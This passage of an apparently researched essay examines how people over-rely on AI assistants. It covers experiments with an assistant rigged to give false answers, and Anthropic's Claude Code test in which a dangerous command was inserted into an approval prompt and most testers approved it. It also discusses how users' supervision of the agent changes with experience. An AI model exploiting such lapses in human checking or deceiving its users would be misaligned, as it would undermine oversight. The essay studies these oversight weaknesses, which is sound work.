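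Skipping the videos was also fairly sensible while the assistant worked properly. People who skipped them with the helpful assistant were only 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate than those who watched, and the AI saved them time. Checking an answer meant watching the clip, just as answering without the assistant did, so someone who checked every answer would have gained little from having it. But the first two rounds contained only six questions, so even someone who knew that all six answers were right could not have ruled out an error rate as high as 39%.

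A minority did become more careful. For short clips, people asked the AI and then watched the relevant part for 7.9% of questions when the AI was helpful and 15.7% when it was giving false answers. Even after watching the relevant part, people with the deceptive assistant were 5 to 9 points less accurate than people with no assistant. This suggests that some looked at the evidence without taking it in, as students did in the 2012 life-support experiment.

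If people check too little because nothing depends on it, rewarding accuracy should help. In the emissions experiment, a bonus for the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect. Shaw and Nave found that paying people for each correct answer and giving them feedback improved performance, but wrong AI answers still lowered it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to wrong AI advice reduced accuracy by about 18 percentage points. Raising the stakes made people with access to the advice less confident but did not significantly change the loss of accuracy.

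Making disagreement take more work had a clearer effect. When Beck and colleagues required workers to replace any figure they rejected with the correct one, the workers missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not fall.

### Approving without reading

Programmers who use AI agents face a task more like the one in the original gauge experiments, because the agent keeps working and occasionally needs their attention. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17%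 early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Here the researchers recorded whether people caught a failure, and the decline fits the system account well. But the testers who had handled 50 requests may have been those who clicked through fastest, and Anthropic did not report whether the timing of the dangerous command was random. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was announcing an automated replacement for human approval. It reported nothing about the testers' attitudes.

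Approving commands unread would be hard to defend on a real project. If reading a command takes five seconds and a dangerous one would destroy eight hours of work, reading every command is worthwhile when more than one in 5,760 is dangerous. After 50 safe commands, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be as high as about 6%. The testers, however, worked in a test environment and had no work of their own to lose.

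Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of requests to run commands but reject 39% of Claude's plans. The high approval rate is not enough to show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. The difference between the rates suggests that people examine some kinds of output much more closely than others, though users may also reject a sound plan because they want something different. A single general attitude toward the agent could not easily explain both figures.

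Supervision also changes with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

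Anthropic interprets the rise in both unread approvals and interruptions as a shift in strategy, though the rise in approvals alone would look like growing complacency. New users approve each step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The railway signallers worked in much the same way.

The interruption rate cannot show whether the new strategy works, because it does not measure how many harmful actions users failed to stop. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reprinted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic writes that the gradual shift suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but notes that the default settings required approval of every action, so part of the change may reflect users adjusting the product to suit their preferences. People who distrust the agent are also unlikely to use it 750 times,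 so new and experienced users may have differed in their attitudes from the start.
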